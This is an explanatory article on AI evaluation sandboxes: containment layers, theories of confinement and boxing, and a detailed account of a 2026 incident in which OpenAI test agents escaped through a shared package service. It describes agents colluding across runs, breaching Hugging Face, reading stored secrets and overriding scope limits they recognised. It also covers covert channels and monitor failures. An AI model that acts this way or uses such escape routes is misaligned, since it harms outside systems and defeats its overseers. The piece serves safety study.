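# How well AI evaluations and sandboxes hold up under stress, and what research on better ones would require

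## What sandboxes and containment do in AI testing

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Developers test powerful agents before releasing them. When a test involves running code or attacking computers, they run the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach or change. Containment includes everything that keeps an agent's effects within the intended limits, such as the sandbox, network rules, password and key handling, monitoring, and ways to shut down a run. (A "regulatory sandbox" is instead a legal arrangement that lets firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.) How well containment works became a public question in 2026, when activity from several tests reached real systems.

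Developers test a model before release to learn what it can do, so they can decide which safeguards to ship with it. OpenAI gives this as the purpose of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it without its production classifiers, the automatic filters that stop the released product from pursuing high-risk hacking. With the filters on, the score would partly measure the filters and would understate what the model could do for anyone who got around them.

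Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does the same. In the runs that its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers, the models kept their safety training but lacked the public product's classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. Developers therefore give some of the most dangerous tasks to the models they understand least, with the fewest restraints, and containment has to prevent harm that product safeguards would otherwise help prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that the practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

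### One run from start to finish

A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives a worked example in the documentation for *Inspect*, an open-source framework it develops with Meridian Labs. Inspect serves as the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, runs the test and records the result.

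The test designer first writes a dataset entry containing the prompt, the correct flag and any files the environment needs. When the run begins, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox for that entry alone, so one attempt cannot affect another. The sandbox may contain two machines, one that runs the agent's commands and another, labeled "victim" in the documentation, that holds the flag. The designer can connect them through an internal network with no link to the outside.

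The harness then sends the prompt to the model. The example prompt describes the model as a capture-the-flag player and instructs it to explore the system, find the flag and submit it. The model replies with reasoning and a command. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which replies with another command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. The example allows three submissions and thirty messages, and a designer can also cap time, cost and the amount of text. A scorer then checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. Finally, Inspect deletes the containers and networks and keeps the log.

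One such attempt is a run, and the record of its reasoning, actions and results is a transcript. Inspect's transcripts include every tool call, every scoring step and the raw request behind every model call. The scorer in this example checks only the answer, so it gives the same mark to an agent that broke into the target as the designer intended and an agent that found the flag somewhere else. Reviewers need the transcript to distinguish the two.

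Capture-the-flag tasks are also simpler and less realistic than real networks, and they represent defenders' monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). UK AISI has therefore moved towards larger "cyber ranges" with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. This realism makes containment harder, because each added feature is one more thing that the agent can touch and that somebody has to configure correctly.

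### Keeping the model outside

In the run above, the model stays on other servers and only its commands enter the sandbox. UK AISI built its sandboxing plugins, released on 7 August 2025, around this separation. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect issues every command from outside the sandbox, so the designer controls which tools the agent has and can switch to a stronger sandbox without rebuilding the test. The toolkit offers three environments of different strengths: Docker containers for getting started, Kubernetes for larger and more complex set-ups, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk work. An accompanying protocol grades isolation along three axes: the tools the agent may use, the protection of the host machine, and the network.

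The separation has gaps. Inspect controls which commands enter the sandbox, but a command can start a program whose later behaviour nobody chose. The sandbox also returns output to Inspect, and UK AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use that output to attack Inspect's own code. UK AISI was still considering defences when it released the toolkit. Finally, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a custom tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside. A web-search tool therefore reaches the internet from outside the sandbox, whatever the sandbox's network settings.

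Developers do not all agree that the controlling software belongs outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, Anthropic ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. One advantage of that design, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, was that no outside process had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed, the product became unusable. Anthropic then moved the control loop outside and judged the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controlled which files and network connections were available to the code the agent ran.

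### The layers of containment

**Containers.** A container is a bundle of programs and files that runs on a host machine with its own view of the file system and a cap on its memory and processor time. These limits keep ordinary accidents inside the container, so an agent that deletes everything it can find deletes only the container's files, and a runaway program exhausts only its own allowance. But all ordinary containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles each request to read a file, send data or claim memory. *Isolation Levels*, part of the testing platform documentation from the independent evaluation organisation METR, states that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. Shayon's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet, which would affect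 every container on the host. UK AISI also warns designers not to rely on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may obtain administrator rights there.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs a second flaw, in the narrower layer between the two, so a virtual machine isolates more than a container does. gVisor is a middle option, a program that imitates a Linux kernel and answers the container's requests itself. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a container running under gVisor never directly touches the host's kernel.

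None of the hardened sandbox options on METR's platform support graphics processors, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container on the shared kernel. Tests of whether an agent can train other models are likely to need one. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating for the weaker isolation by either blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approvals, or using dedicated machines.

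Containers and virtual machines do not block network traffic on their own. Outbound access is any route by which a sandbox can send traffic to other systems, directly or through a shared service, and blocking it requires separate rules. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration turns the network off, but a custom configuration replaces that default entirely. Docker Compose, the tool that reads the file, allows outbound internet access by default, so a custom configuration that omits the one line disabling it leaves the test connected to the internet.

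According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox on METR's platform can by default reach only its own companion containers and an internal name-lookup service. At the stricter of the platform's two levels, whoever launches the evaluation chooses the permitted addresses, and task authors cannot add to them.

Many tasks need some network access, if only to install software. OpenAI's research environment used internal copies of public package registries so that containers would not contact the registries directly. Any allowed access carries risk. After data left one of its products through an approved address, Anthropic concluded that permitting a site gives the agent every function available there. Tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, fall outside the sandbox's network rules, and METR advises treating them as network access.

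Credentials such as passwords, keys and access tokens determine what an agent can do on the systems it reaches. On METR's platform, a trusted process outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model using a short-lived token, and the sandbox holds no key for the model. University of Cambridge guidance on coding agents describes a similar arrangement, in which the token from a user's login stays on the host. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or the agent's own search for a solution. This does not stop the agent from using credentials it finds elsewhere.

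**Monitoring.** Isolation limits where an agent can go, as METR puts it, but not what it does there. A blocking monitor can stop an action before it happens, while an offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards. Either can be a person or a program. People become less attentive as they review more requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Staff supervising a dangerous test may take more care than customers doing their own work, but the number of requests in a long run would make them less attentive too.

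Monitoring can also conflict with isolation. On a computer that runs Claude Cowork, the virtual machine appears to security software as a single process whose contents the software cannot inspect. METR's most tightly networked virtual machines record each program as it starts, which slows them down. A loop that started one program after another started about 35 a second on half a processor, compared with about 410 without the wait for recording.

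**Shutdown.** Limits on messages, time and cost end a run automatically. Operators of METR's platform can also stop a run gracefully or delete it at once, and the platform gives a deleted sandbox at most 30 seconds to close. Shutdown limits further damage but does not undo damage already done to outside systems. Unless an automatic limit ends the run, someone has to notice the problem first.

Engineers call the combination defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. It is hard to keep the protections independent. In a typical Inspect test, a single configuration file sets the memory limits, the shared folders and the network, so one careless edit can weaken several protections at once. Few tests need every layer at full strength, and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* recommends matching containment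 to the risk of the work.

### Stress, escapes and open paths

Four conditions put stress on containment and the test results that depend on it. One is a more capable agent. Anthropic observes that better models make fewer blunders but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Last year's model was therefore easier for a sandbox to contain than a current one is.

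Impossible or very long tasks also put stress on a sandbox. A task is impossible if the agent cannot solve it in the intended way, usually because of a fault in the task or its environment. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that relied on linked online files, but the sandbox blocked internet access. The task was unintentionally impossible, and the agent kept looking for a solution over an extended period. When the intended solution is unavailable, an agent can succeed only by unintended means, and a long run gives it time to try many of them.

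The third condition is hostile or misleading input. Hostile input includes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. Input can also be misleading without an attacker. In the runs that Anthropic investigated, its own prompt incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access. Those runs also involved the fourth condition, faults in the infrastructure, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Conditions that a designer might test separately can therefore occur together.

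An agent can get out of a sandbox by escaping, which means defeating a working barrier, or by taking an open path, where the barrier was missing or misconfigured. The incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July was an escape, because the models had no direct internet access and exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get it. Anthropic's cases were open paths. Even a weak agent can take an open path, and the remedy is to check every route before the test begins. Preventing escapes requires stronger barriers, along with other layers that still hold when an unknown flaw defeats one of them.

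It also matters what a test was meant to measure. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, while other tests examine what it is inclined to do when it has a choice. UK AISI runs both kinds. It tested the hacking skill of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, and in work published on 27 April 2026 it examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent is told to attack, so the attack is evidence of skill but provides little evidence of inclination. The agent's behavior after it sees signs that the target is real provides more, although the exercise wasn't designed to measure inclination. Anthropic saw three models respond to such signs in three different ways, but it cautions against firm conclusions because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

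## Theoretical arguments that containment is fragile

### The confinement problem

Checking every route out of a sandbox before a test requires a list of the routes. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explains why such a list is hard to complete. Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, such as another firm's payroll program. Confining the program means ensuring that, while it runs, it can pass information only to the customer. This must hold for any program, including one written to leak, although a program that tries to leak is allowed to fail.

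The program could leak the data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file that the program's owner can read or sending the owner a message. It could also use parts of the system that nobody meant for communication. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode a little information in the amount. Or it can vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program running there can read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel. It may be very slow, but with suitable coding it works reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed.

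Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would stop it from leaking information. Lampson rejected this rule as "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its developers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, but he still thought confinement possible. The customer could fix the bill and the program's load on the machine in advance, and the operating system could enforce those values, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who found this too expensive could limit the rate of leakage and accept what remained.

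Lampson worried only about secrets getting out, whereas an AI agent can also act on whatever it reaches. In both cases, though, there can be channels that the designer failed to list. Agents in OpenAI's tests, for example, left messages for one another on a software package service that their sandboxes shared, which Lampson would have classed as a storage channel. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that agents inherit the connectivity of the systems they work in, so a designer must consider the whole network around an agent.

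### Fewer safeguards and few layers

The argument that AI tests in particular are fragile has five premises: developers remove safeguards for the test, the remaining isolation has few layers, tests reward persistence, huge numbers of runs expose rare faults, and agents act faster than people respond.

Developers may remove more safeguards than they need to when they run evaluations. An instruction to leave outside systems alone, unlike a filter that blocks hacking, shouldn't lower an agent's score against the permitted target. After its July incident, OpenAI compared the sparse prompts it uses in research with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. Anthropic likewise thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the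 internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Developers could therefore have avoided some of the danger with little effort. But in simulated exercises that Anthropic described in September 2026, some models still acted outside the stated scope.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites survey work covering more than 200 documented vulnerabilities in container systems, from the hardware up to the applications. That count overstates the exposure of any one sandbox, since operators patch known flaws and no sandbox includes every affected component. A better objection to the claim that containment is fragile is that designers can add layers of protection, since several mediocre barriers can be safer than one excellent one.

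### Independent and shared failures

Adding layers to a sandbox helps less if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each fails 1 in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together 1 in 1,000,000 times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). If one shared fault causes every failure, all three fail together 1 in 100 times, so the second and third layers add no protection.

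Dung and Mai point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that ten protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Their paper is about techniques for making models behave safely, but the same arithmetic applies to sandboxes. They compared seven of these techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

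Even a small shared fault removes most of the benefit of layering. Suppose each of three layers fails once in 100 times, and a tenth of those failures come from a fault that defeats all three at once. The whole sandbox then fails about once in 1,000 times, compared with once in a million if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, but one that fails once in 100 times for unrelated reasons would reduce the rate to about one in 100,000. Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to often favour techniques that fail for different reasons over techniques that fail less often.

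A shared fault can come from one careless edit to a configuration file or from relying on the same model twice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab that asks its deployed model to analyse its own sandbox for vulnerabilities. If the model misses a flaw, or has a reason not to mention it, the sandbox and the check on it fail together. Anthropic found a similar problem with a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and when Anthropic later ran the monitor on that transcript, the monitor accepted the reasoning and missed the attack.

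The agent's skill is also a shared cause of failure across layers. Multiplying the layers' failure rates treats failures as independent accidents, but an agent may be searching for a way out, and an agent that can find an unknown flaw in the first layer is more likely than most to find one in the second. The calculation should therefore use the second layer's failure rate against agents that have already beaten the first, which could be well above one in 100 even if the layer's average rate is not.

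In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed a partial solution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) In their design, the system can attack an outer layer only after breaking an inner one, and detectors alert staff to each attempt. The inner layers give people time to shut the system down, even if the outer ones would eventually fail. They also warned about routes that skip layers, such as output that gives the system control without any further break-in. Such routes reduce the containment's "effective depth" below the number of layers in the design.

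### Persistence, scale and speed

An agent that keeps trying solves more tasks than one that gives up, so a test scored on solved tasks favours persistence. Babcock and colleagues expected this persistence to cause trouble. They imagined a system trained only to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. It finds a bug in the game that gives it an otherwise unattainable score, then a bug in the software that runs the game, and ends up running its own code on the server. The system doesn't need to want freedom to do this, because each break-in raises its score.

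Designers would find it hard to prevent sandbox probing by removing unsolvable tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that these tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe their sandboxes. It also reports that the scale of its training, together with small infrastructure faults, makes it difficult to guarantee that every task is solvable as intended. It is also hard to tell an impossible task from one that no model is good enough to solve yet, and a test of maximum capability needs tasks of the second kind.

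Rare containment failures become likely as the number of runs grows. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of including no break-ins, while 100,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. A trial of ordinary size that finds no break-ins is therefore weak evidence of safety.

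The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, and all six took place in one outside partner's environments, which had been left connected to the internet. Checking the network settings could have prevented all six, while a million runs in a properly closed environment would never have revealed that fault. So for open paths, the number of different environments probably matters more than the number of runs.

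More runs give agents more chances to find unknown software flaws, and agents may share what they find. Ryan Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarises an inquiry into OpenAI's July incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, and the agents developed a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours.

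**Speed.** Four hours leaves people little time to respond, especially at night, but the incidents as a whole took much longer. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered one January 2026 incident only in August. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached an outside company. In these cases, people had time to step in but did not know they needed to. An automatic monitor that follows each run as it happens would remove much of the problem.

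However, OpenAI made its estimate in hindsight, and the next incident may not resemble the last. Someone also has to interpret the alert correctly. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated a warning about the same evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

### The boxing debate

Writers on AI risk were arguing about containment, which they called "boxing", long before anyone had capable agents to test. They usually had in mind a system far more intelligent than any person, and much of the early argument was about the people guarding the box. In a role-playing experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2002, he played the AI and persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let it out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later reproduced the result. A game between people is weak evidence about machines, but it illustrates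 how containment could fail without any technical flaw.

One way to make containment safer is to let the AI do less. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting the answers further, to a few fixed choices. Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, later acknowledged that this would make the AI much less useful and much harder to study.

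A 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues moved the debate towards testing and towards a problem that developers still have, which is that a test to find out whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. They wanted a container to do much more than block the internet. It should protect the logs from the system under test, support tripwires that the system cannot remove, make runs repeatable, restore the hardware afterwards and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. Disconnecting the computer from every network does little to meet most of these requirements. No software available in 2016 met them all, but Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build a secure container largely from existing techniques.

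The post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* is more optimistic about containment. It proposes removing the program's access to clocks, networks and randomness, and choosing its training data very carefully. Without a clock, the program cannot read signals hidden in timing, which closes one of Lampson's covert channels. Only random hardware error remains, and the post argues that a system cannot learn anything useful from pure noise, so the program would have only the information its designers gave it, with no loss of performance.

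The proposal depends on an AI that starts out knowing almost nothing about people or computers. Current models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a hacking test has to include realistic software and networks. The boxed system might run just as fast, but it would be unable to do many tasks, including most of those developers now want to test.

*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) also identifies usefulness as an obstacle to containment. Its author had favoured boxing because designers can build in many independent protections, and because even a superintelligent system would struggle to defeat defences it knew nothing about, but gave up on it because companies were already connecting their models to the internet. The prediction that boxing would go unused seems to have been better than most of the technical ones. Babcock and colleagues had similarly expected developers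 to adopt only "light" containment, with overhead comparable to using a software library, until AI became much more capable.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate OpenAI's incident, called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. The argument is more persuasive for escapes than for open paths. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, although it agrees that models should behave well when other protections fail. Defenders can also use better models to look for holes first, as OpenAI plans to do, but whether they will find them quickly enough is an empirical question.

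### The undecidability result

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible. They started from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program and input.

No checker can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program *T* stops on any input *I*. We would write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when *T* stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether *T* stops. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this in every case.

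To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Judging the machine would then mean judging arbitrary programs, so they concluded that "total containment" is impossible in principle. The abstract of an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), doesn't include the word "total". The 2021 version adds that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero. This is a large concession, because engineers don't expect an error rate of exactly zero.

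Within weeks, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones (*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, 2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. In the same way, engineers have proved that particular operating systems work as specified. The researchers add that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, though they concede that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

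CSER is right about the logic, but its design suggestion does not suit current agents, which developers equip with a command line so that they can write and run their own programs. A sandbox offers a different way around the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a controller can stop its harmful actions and allow the rest. A sandbox that blocks all outside traffic does not need to distinguish between them. Lampson, too, wanted to confine arbitrary programs by restricting their surroundings, without predicting what they would do. Developers then have to verify the sandbox, and because it is one particular system, the theorem does not rule out a proof that it works.

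Such a proof would have to cover the kernel, the hardware and every shared service, far more than developers verify for an ordinary test. If a test needs some outside traffic, somebody also has to decide which traffic is harmless, and no procedure can decide that correctly in every case.

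## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes allowed one kind of outside traffic that looked harmless, which was for installing software packages, and the agents got out through the service that handled it. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra.

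The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a flag as proof. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at tasks and work with other agents.

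### The shared package service

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the network separately. Agents on different tasks had no approved way to communicate. Some runs had no internet access, while others could browse through a centrally controlled cache. Agents got software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to fetch packages from the internet and keep copies.

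However, Artifactory weakened the isolation that the sandboxes were supposed to provide. It could reach the internet, although the agents using it could not. Many runs shared it, often with the same credential, and agents could see traces of one another's downloads. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, on 21 July, it called the environment "highly isolated", which was a fair description of each container's direct connections but not of the Artifactory service behind them.

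The agents could use Artifactory as a message board without exploiting any flaw, because the permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave notes for one another. The escape to the internet did rely on flaws in Artifactory, so repairing them would have stopped the escape but left the agents able to communicate.

### Warnings before the attack

The earliest agent-written file that OpenAI has confirmed on Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

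Around late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. This was the first warning, but when Artifactory broke down in July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has not explained whom the team told in May, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

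Training continued after OpenAI missed the warning, and the research model that later led the attack trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that, as the run went on, agents more often probed off-limits infrastructure and shared data with one another without permission. Some of this behaviour earned reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. These retrospective measurements do not prove that training caused the July attack, but they suggest that by July OpenAI needed to correct behaviour the model had learned as well as repair its software.

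On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. On 27 June, a security tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had detected the problem and diagnosed most of it, but this decision was wrong. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One likely factor is that network scanning looks normal in a hacking test, so staff may have thought a model was just doing its task a little too broadly.

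The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their heavy use crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online. The rebuild erased the message board.

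OpenAI repaired the service that the agents had attacked, but did not change the model, the tasks or the agents' need for a shared service. This would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment.

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The earliest runs in the outside investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC, and by 00:06 the next day agents had reached an outside website through the rebuilt service, so the repairs had held for about three hours against new runs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used monitors that read agents' chains of thought on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

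Staff had noticed something wrong three times before the attack on Hugging Face, so more sensitive alarms alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also needed a rule that unexpected communication or internet access stops a test, and someone with the authority and information to apply it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

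### The attack

After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. The specified bug could not reveal the flag because the program discarded the bug's output. The agent had noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory service, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

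The agent that started this message board had a limited budget. About ten hours after its first post, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of their work was on ways to cheat on ExploitGym.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about the test. On 10 July, an agent found and shared login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent exploited an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's systems to obtain private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. Greenblatt and the METR researchers counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and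 were still active during it. More than 90% of them took part. Including agents that arrived later, about 700 took part.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker. They also used accounts at other companies that had no connection to Hugging Face's users. In its July updates, OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services, one of which the agents used to relay traffic and another to store data.

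The attack slowed early on 12 July, and nobody has publicly explained why. At about 01:30 UTC, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, since none of the agents had discussed running out of budget together. OpenAI does not credit any of its safeguards with stopping them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack might have gone further if the stopped runs had continued, so its size may partly reflect luck.

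The evidence suggests that the agents were organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. The newcomer with the large budget issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents asked one another to hold off from shared equipment or to veto risky plans, and these requests often worked. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead, and others ignored requests to pause. Any agent could reuse what another had posted, so they could do damage without tight organisation.

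### Detection

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

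The alert that led OpenAI to end the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and a security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and created a highly privileged workload on OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI had days to act in July's earlier episodes but only a few hours in this one, so even a same-day response came too late to prevent serious access.

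Staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found its credentials among files the agents had stored at an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Impossible tasks, long runs and other agents

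The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This is strong evidence that agents turned to the message board when they were stuck, but it doesn't show that all 198 tasks were impossible.

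However, the number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its targets (roughly 270 to 360 tasks) cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That estimate may be too high, but OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the agent submitted the right flag, so a model could have "solved" some impossible tasks without using the intended flaw. In that case, OpenAI's list of unsolved tasks would omit some of the tasks most likely to lead an agent to cheat.

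Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had given agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any it offers to customers, to measure the most the models could do. Agents may become more willing to try forbidden methods the longer they work on a problem, or longer runs may just give them more time to find the message board. OpenAI favours the first explanation and reports that its agents rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time, but the second could also be true. Under either explanation, a short trial run of the same test would have understated the danger.

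The prompt told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, so unclear instructions do not explain the attack. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

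That second agent's reasoning suggests that other agents influenced it. OpenAI describes another case in which an agent paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But when the investigators had an AI model search all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it found only three to six real examples, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Some thought that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A clear reporting channel might have helped a few of them, but agents that considered the message board a proper authority might still have reported to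 it instead.

### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI released little information at first. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July. OpenAI added a seven-point update to its original post at the same time, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). The METR and Redwood investigation gave people outside the two companies their first chance to study the agents' reasoning at length.

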